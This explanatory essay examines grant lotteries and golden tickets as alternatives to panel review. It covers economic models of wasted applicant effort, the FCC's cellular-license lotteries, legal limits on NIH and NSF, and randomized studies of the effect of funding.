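Suppose 100 scientists have ideas worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units, and the funder has ten awards. For simplicity, suppose also that reviewers make no mistakes, a proposal of a given quality takes everyone the same effort to write, and *v*₀ and *k* are zero. The scientist whose idea is worth 90 would put in effort worth up to 90 units to win, so the ten scientists with better ideas must each put in 90 to stay ahead.

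If the funder instead draws lots among the best 50, a one in five chance of funding is worth 10 units to the scientist whose idea is worth 50. The 50 scientists with better ideas then need to spend only 10 units each to stay ahead.

| | Best ten win | Draw among the best 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 50 |
| Effort per applicant | 90 | 10 |
| Total effort | 900 | 500 |
| Value of the funded research | 955 | 755 (on average) |
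| Net gain to science | 55 | 255 |

The lottery funds less valuable research, but the effort it saves outweighs that loss. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per award depends on the share of scientists who qualify for the draw, not on the number of awards. A draw for ten awards among 50 qualifying scientists is as efficient per award as a contest with 50 awards.

Private rewards make contests more wasteful because applicants work harder to win them. If a grant also brings each winner 20 units of prestige and job security, the ten winners each put in 110 units of effort. Their total effort of 1,100 then exceeds the 955 units of research the grants pay for, and science would be better off without the program. The lottery still produces a net gain of 55 units.

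Gross and Bergstrom's full model also assumes that reviewers make mistakes and that good ideas are easier to write up. They chose its numerical values for illustration, so NSF can't use the model to estimate how many hours a lottery would save.

### What if anyone can enter?

In the example, five times as many people apply to the lottery as to the contest, but total effort is lower. In both columns, total effort equals the number of awards times the value of an award to the non-applicant who would gain most from one. That is 10 × 90 = 900 in the contest and 10 × 50 = 500 in the lottery. The lottery saves work because that person has a less valuable idea and would put less effort into getting it funded.

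If everyone values the grant equally and anyone can enter, additional applications cancel out the time saved by making each one easier. Suppose a funder has 20 awards, each worth $100,000 to the person who wins it, and an application takes $10,000 worth of time. People keep applying as long as their expected gain exceeds the value of that time. With 200 applications, each has a 10% chance of winning, worth $10,000, so nobody else has a reason to apply. If the funder halves the time an application takes, people keep applying until there are 400 applications, and the total time used is still worth $2 million.

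Reviewers are worse off. The time of reviewers and panelists in the British study cost about £2,700 per application, so the table assumes $3,000.

| Cost of applying | Applications | Chance of winning | Applicants' total cost | Reviewing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 200 | 10% | $2 million | $0.6 million |
| $5,000 | 400 | 5% | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| $500 | 4,000 | 0.5% | $2 million | $12 million |

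This calculation fails when there are too few eligible applicants. If only 250 researchers are eligible and each can apply once, all of them apply, spending $5,000 each and $1.25 million in total. A cap on applications can have the same effect when more researchers are eligible.

Screening for quality can also deter weaker researchers from applying. Suppose 200 researchers have ideas strong enough to be sure of entering the draw, and everyone else has a one in four chance of passing the screening. If only the strong researchers apply, each has a 10% chance of funding. A weaker researcher would have a 2.5% chance, worth $2,500, which is less than the $5,000 cost of applying. The applicants' total cost falls to $1 million. But if weaker researchers had a more than one in two chance of passing the screening, applying would be worthwhile for them too.

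Fast Grants shows how much time a short application can save. Its form took 30 minutes, so its roughly 6,000 applications took about 3,000 hours in total, or 12 hours per award. But the program limited who could apply and was too new for applicants to have learned what its reviewers liked. Gross and Bergstrom say their results apply mainly to long-running competitions, where people have had time to adjust.

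### What applicants have done so far

The lottery for New Zealand's Explorer Grants seems to have saved applicants little work. Most applicants told Liu and colleagues that the possibility of a draw did not change how long they spent preparing, while 16% said they spent less time and 5% said they spent more. The median was ten days for a six-page application. Liu and colleagues think the draw made little difference because applicants still had to convince a panel before they could enter it. The draw also did little to reduce the reward for a good application, since an approved application usually had a high chance of funding.

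The number of Explorer applications seems to have risen and fallen with the odds of winning. In 2013, 3 of 116 applicants won, and the next year 24 people applied. In 2017, 11 of 34 applicants won, and applications then rose to 60. These numbers fit the free-entry argument, but other things may have affected them. For example, researchers may have used up a stock of old ideas in the first round.

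Elsewhere, lotteries have usually attracted more applications. Davies and Ingram report that applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by 32% after it introduced a draw. They also cite a review for UKRI that found increases at three other funders, reportedly because applicants thought they had a better chance. At the University of Leeds, where the draw decided only one award, applications fell slightly, from 35 to 32.

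More applications don't necessarily mean more work in total. If each British Academy applicant spent 24% less time than before, the 32% increase in applications would have left total effort unchanged. A funder could check whether effort changed by asking applicants how long they spent applying, both before and after it introduced a draw.

### The cellular-license lotteries

The largest example of speculative entry comes from US telephone regulation. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, had to choose companies to run cellular networks. It had traditionally held comparative hearings, where rival applicants argued their cases much as they would in court. Applicants for cellular licenses prepared market and engineering studies and found landlords willing to host their antennas, according to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*.

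The FCC had no authority to auction licenses, so it turned to lotteries to save time. GAO's *Preliminary Information on the Federal Communications Commission’s Spectrum Allocation and Assignment Process* (2005), a briefing from Congress's audit agency, says the FCC used lotteries mainly from 1984 to 1993, drawing winners at random from qualified applicants.

A license was worth a great deal even to someone who didn't plan to build a network, because the winner could sell it. The Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum* describes an "enormous number of applications" from firms and individuals trying to improve their odds. Gregson's *Auction Band Plays On as FCC Tries to Tune Licensing Sour Notes* (1997) reports that "application mills" made millions before the draws took place.

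According to GAO, critics argued that lottery winners were not always the applicants best suited to provide the service, so several years could pass before a license reached a company that could use it. Lotteries were still faster than hearings. The FCC later reported that hearings took an average of 720 days, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. The Congressional Budget Office also found auctions quicker and cheaper than hearings or lotteries. Congress ended the FCC's authority to hold lotteries in 1997.

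Grants are less attractive to speculators than FCC licenses were, because a researcher can't sell a grant to another laboratory and has to spend the money on the project. But a grant still pays salaries and helps careers, so a researcher with a mediocre idea has some reason to apply. The FCC's experience also shows the danger of checking only whether applicants qualify. A grant lottery with a very low screening threshold could have the same problem.

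### When writing costs almost nothing

Funders already have more applications than they can comfortably handle. Applications to UKRI rose 83%, from 16,355 in 2017–18 to 29,927 in 2024–25, while awards rose only 3%. The average application's chance of success therefore fell by about 44%. These totals don't show how much of the growth came after late 2022, when ChatGPT made it easy to produce a fluent draft.

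A language model can now turn a page of notes into a full proposal, with a budget justification and a data plan, in minutes. Pollitt and colleagues collected their data between April 2022 and June 2023, so their figure of 25 days mostly reflects proposals written without AI.

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, making proposals easier to write doesn't by itself make a contest less wasteful. Applicants respond by writing stronger proposals, because the effort they are willing to put in depends on the grant's value and the number of awards. The model also assumes that good ideas are easier to write up than bad ones, which is partly why a strong proposal is evidence of a good idea. If a language model makes both equally easy to write up, a polished proposal becomes weaker evidence. This is a problem for lotteries as well as ordinary panels, because someone still has to judge which proposals enter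 the draw.

### Caps, quotas and shorter forms

In September 2025 NIH began limiting each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year. Few people would reach that limit, since the researchers in von Hippel and von Hippel's survey submitted about one proposal a year. But one of the British applicants had submitted 47 in three years. A cap stops a few people from sending a funder many AI-written proposals each, but it doesn't stop thousands of others from sending one.

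Limits on the number of applications per person matter more in a lottery, because someone who splits one idea into five thin proposals, each good enough to enter the draw, gets five chances to win. Fang and Casadevall's plan for NIH avoided this by allowing each researcher only one application per draw.

Some funders instead limit how many proposals each university can submit. These quotas reduce the number that reach the funder, but they move much of the competition inside the university, where researchers have to be selected before they can apply. Some of the British applicants complained that these internal selections added to their work. An unusual idea also has to get past one more committee. The hidden-goals team, for example, might lose its university's only place to a famous colleague with a safer project.

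Funders have had disappointing results when they tried to save applicants time more directly, by asking for shorter applications. In 2012 two biology divisions at NSF replaced their twice-yearly competitions with a yearly one that began with a preliminary proposal. According to Gross and Bergstrom, this didn't meaningfully reduce applicants' total workload, and NSF later abandoned it. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it than before. This fits the contest model, in which applicants compete just as hard on whatever the funder still asks for.

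Funders could at least postpone some of the paperwork. In the British survey, applicants spent 9% of their time on the budget, another 9% on items such as data plans and justifications of costs, and 4% on letters of support. If a funder asked for these only after reviewers had approved the science, rejected applicants could save about a fifth of their time, unless they spent it polishing the rest of the application.

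Removing deadlines may also reduce the number of applications. NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) reports that proposals were about 10% below their 2018 level, and the National Science Board attributes much of the drop to programs that stopped setting deadlines. Without a deadline, researchers may wait until an idea is ready. The board also wanted to know whether the drop had made the applicant pool less diverse.

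When applicants review each other's proposals, each application brings a reviewer with it, but the duty to review also makes applying more expensive. In the free-entry example, suppose an application costs $5,000 and the funder adds $2,000 worth of reviewing. The number of applications then falls from 400 to about 286. Applicants still spend $2 million in total, but about $570,000 of that goes into reviewing that the funder would otherwise have to get from someone else.

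Distributed peer review may choose different projects than a panel would, however. In *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, Stafford, Butters and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 140 proposals. The panel chose 11 and the applicants chose 10, but they agreed on only three. Random choices would have overlapped on less than one proposal on average, so the two groups agreed more than chance would predict, but most winners still depended on who was judging. Applicants may also have a language model do their reviewing, so funders would need a way to check that they had read the proposals.

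## Can US science agencies use lotteries and golden tickets lawfully and accountably?

Most funders that have tried lotteries or golden tickets are foreign or private. A US agency would have to make them comply with American law. Congress wrote a voting requirement for NIH into statute, while NSF made most of its own review rules and can change them with a memo.

### NIH's majority rule

As reformers often complain, NIH can't fund a peer-reviewed proposal unless a majority of the review group recommends approval. Congress imposed this limit on the Secretary of Health and Human Services in 1993, and it appears in the U.S. Code's *Peer review requirements* and the section that follows it, 42 U.S.C. 289a-1. Since 2007, a majority of an advisory council, which looks at applications after the reviewers, has also had to recommend the proposal. Councils usually agree with the reviewers, according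 to a 2004 NIH rule notice.

NIH can't make an award that a majority of reviewers opposes, but it doesn't have to follow their recommendation to make one. *What matters must be reviewed for grants?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes reviewers' recommendations to NIH advisory unless another law makes them binding. Congress also left the Secretary free to set priorities among approved proposals, so NIH doesn't have to fund them in order of score.

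NIH could probably hold a lottery without new legislation, as long as the review group and the council had approved everything in the pool. Fang and Casadevall's plan for a draw among applications with merit would meet that condition. New Zealand's rule, which requires yes votes from two of three reviewers, would also meet it if those three were the whole review group. Avin's pool of proposals with unknown merit would be harder to approve, because reviewers may not want to recommend an idea when they can't tell whether it's good.

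The rule constrains golden tickets more directly. Suppose an NIH panel has 21 members. One loves a proposal, 12 find it sound but unexciting, and 8 would reject it. Thirteen members recommend approval, so NIH could fund the proposal on the enthusiast's ticket, ahead of others with better scores. But if 12 would reject it and 8 find it sound, NIH can't legally fund it, even with the ticket.

Congress didn't define a recommendation for approval, so how many divisive proposals a panel approves depends heavily on what it votes on. A panel that votes on whether a proposal is competent research will approve many more of them than one that votes on whether NIH should fund it.

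Stuart Buck, who runs the Good Science Project, wants Congress to let NIH waive the rule for experiments. In a policy paper for rebuilding.tech, he proposes a Center for NIH Innovation that could, for example, let program officers use a golden ticket or hold a limited lottery. A golden ticket that overrides a majority needs a waiver, but the lottery may not.

Buck's sample bill is much broader than that. The center could waive any requirement of the Public Health Service Act that stood in the way of a test, and courts couldn't review which funding models it tested or which participants it chose. Barring court review would keep rejected applicants from delaying an experiment with lawsuits, but it might also protect an official who used the experiment to favor friends. Congress could instead waive only the majority-vote requirements, for a fixed number of grants. Buck wants the center to publish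 its results, with exceptions for reasons such as patient privacy.

### NSF's freer hand

Congress has specified the criteria NSF must use to evaluate proposals, but it has not required a panel vote. The 2017 American Innovation and Competitiveness Act requires the agency to keep intellectual merit and broader impacts as the basis for evaluation. NSF must also report to Congress within 30 days of changing its merit review process.

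The number of reviewers, the panel meeting and the program officer's role are agency policy, so NSF's leadership could cut the minimum from three reviews to two with a memorandum. The memorandum, published by the University of Utah, took effect immediately. In it, NSF also promised that future calls would give it "maximum flexibility" to choose the type of review once proposals arrive. NSF explains in slides on its new guide that a law on government paperwork requires it to seek public comment on its grant policies at least every three years.

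NSF could probably introduce a lottery or golden ticket about as easily as it cut the number of reviews, as long as reviewers first judge each proposal on both criteria. Later leaders could drop either one just as easily.

By statute, the National Science Board sets NSF's policies within limits set by the President and Congress, so the decision to adopt an agency-wide lottery seems to belong to the board. But NSF's managers haven't always waited for the board. They issued the two-review memorandum on December 1, 2025, and Cobb reports that they updated the board on their review reforms on February 25, 2026, shortly after the board released its own report on merit review.

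### Is a draw arbitrary?

Government-wide grant regulations also require an agency to run a merit review that aims to select the recipients "most likely to be successful" in achieving the program's goals (2 CFR 200.205). The agency must describe its selection process in the call for proposals, so NSF couldn't introduce a lottery after people had applied under the usual rules.

A draw among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart fits that aim well. It is harder to defend a draw among every proposal above a low threshold, because the agency would knowingly give a proposal that scored 8 the same chance as one that scored 5.5.

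Rejected applicants could also try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The legal test is about the agency's reasoning, even though a random choice is arbitrary in the everyday sense. Since the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision in 1983, judges have asked whether an agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a sensible explanation for its decision. NSF would have to explain why it used a lottery and set the threshold where it did, but not why one qualified proposal was drawn before another.

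Other federal agencies have used lotteries. Congress let the FCC award licenses by lottery. Immigration authorities have drawn lots among employers' petitions for skilled-worker visas, and a federal judge in Oregon upheld the practice in *Walker Macy v. USCIS* (2017). The judge decided that case under immigration law, so it is only an analogy for research grants. No US court seems to have ruled on a grant lottery.

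An applicant who lost to someone with a worse score would have the strongest case against a draw. If the agency had measured how noisy its reviewers' scores are, as SNSF does, it could show why it treated the two proposals as equals. A threshold chosen by intuition, such as 3.5, would be harder to defend.

Courts might never rule on many losing applicants' challenges. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review how an agency divides a lump sum from Congress, though it left room for constitutional claims.

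The table gives a rough reading of these rules, leaving aside the approval of political appointees.

| Design | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Draw among near-ties that reviewers approved | probably lawful now | probably lawful now |
| Draw that includes proposals most reviewers rejected | needs a change in the law | possible, but open to challenge |
| Ticket for an approved proposal with a middling score | probably lawful now | probably lawful now |
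| Ticket for a proposal most reviewers rejected | needs a change in the law | probably lawful, since program officers can already overrule a panel |

### Can an appointee refuse a winner?

Even a lawful lottery draw may not be final. Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which President Trump signed on August 7, 2025, requires each agency head to name a senior appointee to oversee the review of new funding calls and discretionary awards (grants for which the agency chooses the recipients). Awards must advance the President's priorities where those apply. According to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2025), these priorities include policies on race and gender and on universities' overhead costs.

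Under the order, agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. Appointees must use their own judgment and may not routinely defer to reviewers. At NSF, the Chief Science Officer makes this judgment.

So an appointee can refuse a proposal that has won a draw, and a promise to fund every proposal drawn would conflict with the order. Honoring every golden ticket automatically would also conflict with it, because the agency would be treating one reviewer's opinion as binding when the order doesn't allow it to treat even a whole panel's opinion that way.

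An agency could reduce the problem by having the appointee check the whole pool before the draw. In the earlier example of 40 proposals for 20 awards, the appointee would make 40 checks instead of 20. The appointee would still have judged every project, and the agency could then promise to refuse a winner only if something new came to light, such as fraud.

Statutes and the Constitution still limit the reasons for which appointees can refuse an award under the order. At NIH, the Secretary can't withhold money from an approved project on ethical grounds without first convening an ethics board of 14 to 20 people from outside the federal government. If most of the board supports the project, the Secretary can refuse on those grounds only by finding that the board's recommendation is arbitrary and capricious. However, the Secretary may still turn down an approved project because other projects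 have higher priority, which weakens this protection.

The First Amendment may be another limit. More than a dozen researchers argue in a class action that NIH's grant screening violates it (Knott 2026, *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit*). A lottery could make such claims easier to prove. An agency can usually justify rejecting a proposal by saying that others were better, but it would need another reason to reject one that reviewers had approved and the draw had selected.

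The White House also wants to put the order's approach into regulations. On May 29, 2026, its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed changes to the government-wide grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Every discretionary award would have to pass a "new pre-issuance review", according to AIP. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

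Congress then used a stopgap funding bill to block the rule through December 11, 2026. The House passed the bill 370 to 48 (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*), and OMB's director now plans to apply the rule from January 1. NSF had drafted its new guide to match the OMB proposal but has dropped that plan (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). It will deal with any changes to the government-wide rules once they are final (FASEB, 2026). The delay doesn't suspend the order itself, so the check by NSF's Chief Science Officer doesn't depend on the new rule.

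### The plan for an NSF lottery

Congress could also pass a law limiting refusals, and a published plan for an NSF pilot includes draft wording. In 2022, Sharma and colleagues proposed a "second chance" lottery for proposals that reviewers rate as good enough but NSF doesn't fund. They cite an NSF report in which nearly 70% of proposals were equally meritorious but only a third of all proposals won funding. More than half of the meritorious proposals therefore went unfunded, even if every award went to one of them.

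Under the draft bill, NSF's technology directorate would hold a separate draw for each of the agency's other directorates, once a year for three years, among proposals that NSF had turned down. To qualify, a proposal would need to:

- reach a minimum review score set by the head of the technology directorate
- ask for no more than twice the median request in its field's directorate
- still be timely in a program officer's opinion

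NSF would also draw ranked alternates in case a winner withdrew. Winners would go straight to the grants office, which could refuse them only for fraud, abuse or something similarly egregious.

That last clause would matter much more today than in 2022 because, as an act of Congress, it would override Executive Order 14332. The same promise in an NSF policy guide would not. But the plan would still let the head of the technology directorate influence the result by adding any entry criteria that seemed necessary, and let program officers keep a proposal out by calling it untimely.

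The plan would help divisive proposals less than its name suggests, because proposals get a second chance based on their overall score. A minimum score of Very Good would exclude the hidden-goals proposal.

Sharma and colleagues wanted Congress to add the idea to one of the large science bills it was then debating. The three years in the draft, 2022 to 2024, have passed, and NSF doesn't seem to have held such a lottery.

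### The July 2026 instructions

The White House is pushing agencies in a similar direction, mostly without new laws. On July 21, 2026, it published Kratsios's report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, and a memorandum on research priorities for the 2028 budget. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* describes one aim as moving funding "beyond slow consensus peer review".

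Research agencies had 90 days, or until October 19, to submit plans for carrying out the memorandum's priority practices. According to McKenzie, these include developing new funding mechanisms and studying which programs have the greatest impact.

Agencies have a strong reason to cooperate, because they also had to reflect the memorandum in their budget requests to OMB. But a memorandum can't change a statute, so although NIH could respond with a lottery among approved applications, it would still need Congress to authorize a golden ticket that overrides a majority of reviewers.

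The instructions are also in tension with Executive Order 14332. The report encourages agencies to trust a single reviewer over a panel, but the order forbids them to defer routinely to any reviewer. Agencies can follow both only if a golden ticket is a recommendation that an appointee can reject. McKenzie does describe the report's version as letting reviewers "recommend" unconventional proposals.

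### Blame, reasons and influence

Officials have personal reasons to prefer a panel. Kratsios calls the panel a liability shield, and Buck writes that NIH officials dread being called before Congress because famous scientists are upset about how the agency gave out money. Buck proposes making one team responsible for experiments and giving it a budget and a clear mandate.

A lottery gives officials a different defense if a famous scientist loses, because they can say that the agency followed its published rule and the scientist was unlucky. This doesn't help when a silly-sounding project wins, because somebody had to let it into the pool. Officials would then have to point to the reviewers who screened it, much as they do now. A golden ticket makes one expert responsible for the choice, at least if the agency records who used the ticket and why.

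Critics of lotteries object that a draw gives losers no reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to explain briefly why they denied a written application. "Your proposal qualified but lost the draw" is a brief and true explanation, but it doesn't help applicants write a better proposal. This matters less in a second-chance lottery, where applicants already have their reviews. A panel's reasons can also mislead applicants. If a proposal lost because it got a strict reviewer, the team may spend months fixing the weaknesses listed in the review and do no better next time.

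Lotteries help accountability mainly because they are hard to rig without leaving evidence. Suppose 8 of the 40 proposals in a pool are on a topic that officials dislike, and the agency makes 20 awards. A fair draw funds four of the eight on average, and funds none only about once in 600 rounds. If the agency publishes the pool and all eight lose, outsiders have good reason to be suspicious. Nobody could make a similar calculation for a panel, which can always say that the eight were weaker.

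Officials could still remove the eight before the draw, and the draw would look fair. To guard against that, an agency would have to report how many approved proposals it kept out of the pool, and why. It would also have to conduct the draw in the open, as SNSF does by filming it, so that staff couldn't repeat it until they liked the result.

Golden tickets are easier to steer than lotteries, because an official who wants a particular proposal to win only has to arrange for a friend of the applicant to review it. In the draw for 20 awards among 40 proposals, the friend might help get the proposal into the pool, but it would then have only a 50% chance of winning. A program officer's discretion is even easier to steer, since a superior can pressure the officer without involving any reviewer.

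Supporters of political oversight would answer that it is partly meant to steer research funding. An elected President appoints officials to spend public money on the public's priorities, they would argue, while reviewers are unelected and usually anonymous to applicants. A White House spokesperson said the order "restores merit-based grantmaking", according to APS News. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, replied that appointees could choose projects based on their personal interests.

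The democratic argument is a good reason to let elected leaders decide how much to spend on AI or cancer, but it is weaker for individual grants because voters can't judge refusals they never hear about. At the July hearing, Kratsios denied that the White House science office reviewed individual NSF grants, and Representative George Whitesides then said his office had received information that contradicted this. McKenzie asked NSF whether political appointees were involved in its grant decisions and got no reply.

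## What can a grant lottery reveal about the effect of funding?

A published pool and a fair draw let outsiders check an agency's honesty. They also let researchers measure whether a grant makes any difference to the research that follows, which funders rarely know.

Most funders can only report what their winners produced. NIH's New Innovator Award, announced in 2007, has paid for impressive projects, but Brookings (2023) notes that without an experiment it is extremely hard to show that the award supported research nobody else would have funded.

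### Why winners look better

Funded scientists differ from rejected ones before the money arrives, so comparing their later output doesn't isolate the effect of funding. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 grants, and the grants have no effect on how much anyone publishes. Half the applicants are strong researchers who will each publish ten papers in the next five years, and the other half will each publish six. If the panel funds 40 of the strong researchers and 10 of the others, the winners will average 9.2 papers and the losers 6.8.

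Adjusting for past publications makes funded and unfunded researchers easier to compare, but it can miss whether a researcher's output was already rising. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect of Russian grants on the output of young medical researchers. Pooling the Russian data with studies from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small apparent benefit, which the analysis attributed to young scientists who already published often and whose output was rising anyway.

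If the funder instead draws 50 winners by lot from the same 100 people, the winners and the losers will each include about 25 strong researchers. Both groups will average about eight papers if the grants do nothing, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the grants. The draw also evens out traits that nobody recorded, such as ambition or a supportive department.

Winners and losers can be fairly compared only within a single round, because the chance of winning can change between rounds. In New Zealand's Explorer Grants, 3 of the 17 applications in the 2013 draw won, compared with 11 of 13 in 2017. If all the years were pooled, nearly half the losers would come from 2013 but very few of the winners would, so any difference between those years would look like an effect of funding. The 2016 and 2018 rounds had no losers to compare with the winners.

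### The New Zealand trial

Barnett, who had praised lotteries in 2016, later used the Explorer Grants for what seems to be the first randomized study of how medical research funding affects scientists' output. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, August 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

They report the results as rate ratios, which divide the winners' rate by the losers' rate. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

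| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

Winners published slightly less than losers and got slightly more citations, but the intervals are very wide. If the losers published four papers a year, the winners' true rate could plausibly be from 2.7 to 5.6. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept, according to HERC, a health economics center at Oxford.

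The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect, so it would be a mistake to cite this result as evidence that grants don't work. Judging by the width of the interval for publications, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the grants raised output by about 70%. An Explorer Grant pays for one small exploratory project, which few people would expect to raise a scientist's total output that much. To detect a 10% rise, the trial would have needed roughly 2,600 researchers.

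### How many people does it take?

A simpler outcome makes the problem easier to see. Suppose half the losers in a draw go on to win a larger grant, and the researchers want to know whether winning the draw improves those odds. If *p*₁ is the losers' success rate and *p*₂ is the winners', the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

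The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power.

| The grant raises the success rate from 50% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | 36 |
| 70% | 91 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,561 |

Most grant lotteries are far too small to detect anything but a very large effect of funding. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. New Zealand's first seven rounds produced 56 winning applications and 30 that lost the draw, and the Swiss draw of March 2021 involved nine proposals.

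The British Academy's lottery is the exception, with around 900 applications a round, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* (2026). If 60% pass the screening and 27% of all applicants win, each round has about 243 winners and 297 people who qualified but lost. Two rounds would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60%.

No results of this kind seem to have come out yet. The British Academy says it is working with Barnett and Clarke, and has promised a full analysis of the lottery's effect on grant outcomes once the trial ends, now due in 2028. The trial's grants are worth at most £10,000, so they may well have a smaller effect than New Zealand's, and a smaller effect takes more people to detect.

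### What the comparison misses

Some applicants who lose the lottery find money elsewhere, so comparing winners with losers understates the effect of funding. Suppose a grant raises someone's chance of success from 50% to 60%, but 40% of the losers get a similar grant from another funder. The losers' success rate becomes 54%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Researchers who know how many losers found money can correct for this by dividing the 6 points by 0.6, the share of losers who remained unfunded, to recover the 10 points. But detecting the smaller gap takes about 1,060 people in each group instead of 385.

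The uncorrected 6 points is the more useful figure for some purposes, such as deciding whether to keep a program. If the program disappeared, other funders would fund some of its applicants, and the uncorrected figure includes that effect.

The result also applies only to proposals in the pool. It doesn't cover favorites that the funder pays for directly or proposals that reviewers reject, so the New Zealand trial can't show what would happen if HRC funded the ideas its panel turned down.

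Timing and measurement are bigger problems for a program that wants transformative ideas. An Explorer Grant can last two years, so a follow-up of 3.8 years leaves little time for papers to appear and almost none for other scientists to cite them. Novel papers take especially long to collect citations. Vingre adds that publication and citation counts miss useful failures, such as an experiment that doesn't work but produces a new method, or a null result that changes the next proposal. If the hidden-goals team discovered that planted goals are easy to find but that an inspector can't learn anything about natural ones from them, the field would have learned something important, but the only output might be one rarely cited paper.

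### Using the funding line instead

Most funders don't hold lotteries, so economists often use a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a funder scores proposals out of 10 and funds everything that gets at least 7. A proposal with 6.9 is almost the same as one with 7.1, but only the second gets money. Researchers plot later output against score and look for a jump at the cutoff of 7.

Suppose unfunded applicants who scored 6.9 later publish an average of 8 papers, and funded applicants who scored 7.1 publish 9.2. Some of that 1.2-paper difference may reflect the scores. If an extra 0.2 points goes with 0.2 more papers elsewhere on the scale, the remaining difference of one paper is the estimated effect of the grant.

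Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, applied this method to all applications for NIH's standard research grants and postdoctoral training grants from 1980 to 2000. They estimated that either kind of award led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a rise of about 7% for a standard research grant. At the New Zealand trial's level of precision, a lottery would need more than 5,000 researchers to detect an effect that small.

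The method's great advantage is that funders already have the data, often on many thousands of applications. But it relies on the score deciding who gets money. If staff also fund promising proposals below the line, their judgment as well as luck separates the applicants who get money from those who don't. NSF has never had a firm line, and NIH's move away from paylines will make the method harder to apply to its future data. New Zealand's panel gives yes-or-no votes instead of scores, so the method would hardly work there.

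Comparisons near the funding line can also go wrong if researchers lose track of some applicants. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* gives an example. Among people who applied again, those who had narrowly missed funding the first time later had a higher citation impact than those who had narrowly won it. Rejection may have made them better scientists, but it is more likely that rejected applicants reapplied mainly if their research had gone well in the meantime. A lottery study would have the same problem if it followed only the losers who reapplied.

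Other studies adjust for differences between applicants without relying on a sharp funding cutoff. In *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) used panel evaluations to correct for selection at New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which supports basic research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares British applicants after weighting them so that winners and losers have similar recorded traits. It reports no significant effect on publications or citations but a large one on later research income, especially from grants the researchers led themselves.

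That last result is interesting because a grant might help a scientist win more grants without helping them produce more research. The method can't adjust for unrecorded traits, so a lottery would be a good way to check the result. Barnett and colleagues' published abstract gives no figures for later income.

### Does the draw choose better than a panel?

Comparing winners with losers measures the effect of funding, but not how well a lottery selects whom to fund. Even if New Zealand's winners had produced twice as much as the losers, HRC would not know whether its panel could have picked better winners. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, a teaching edition of Li and Agha's paper, makes the same distinction for NIH. A grant can help someone keep a laboratory running even if the reviewers chose badly.

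| What researchers compare | What they learn |
|---|---|
| People who won and lost the same draw | whether the money helped |
| Projects a panel chose and projects drawn from the same pool | whether the panel can rank good proposals |
| Qualifying applications assigned at random to a draw or a panel | which method picks better projects |
| Whole rounds or calls assigned at random to a draw or a panel | which method works better once applicants have reacted to it |

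The Volkswagen Foundation compared projects picked by its jury with projects drawn by lottery. Everyone in a single round responds to the same call, so a funder could learn whether a lottery attracts bolder proposals only by randomly choosing which rounds use one.

Comparing a lottery with a panel takes even more projects than comparing lottery winners with losers, because the two methods often pick the same proposals. Suppose 20 good proposals compete for ten awards. The panel's ten favorites each have a 60% chance of success, and the other ten each have a 50% chance. A lottery picks five from each group on average, so its projects succeed 55% of the time. The panel's favorites are ten points more likely to succeed than the other proposals, but funding them improves on the lottery's success rate by only five points. Detecting that difference would take about 1,530 funded projects under each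 method.

*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a trial would involve at a large British funder of health research. Applications would first have to meet a minimum standard. The funder would then randomly assign them to a draw or a committee, and later compare how much patients benefited from the projects each selected.

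A 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations requires 132 funded projects under each method. If one application in five is funded, the funder needs 1,320 applications. At 180 suitable applications a year, awarding the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final results would arrive around year 17.

Running the trial might cost only about £1 million, since the funder would be awarding the grants anyway. The main obstacle is time. Several funders could share the work, but they would have to agree on what to measure, and a result from pooled programs might not apply to any one of them.

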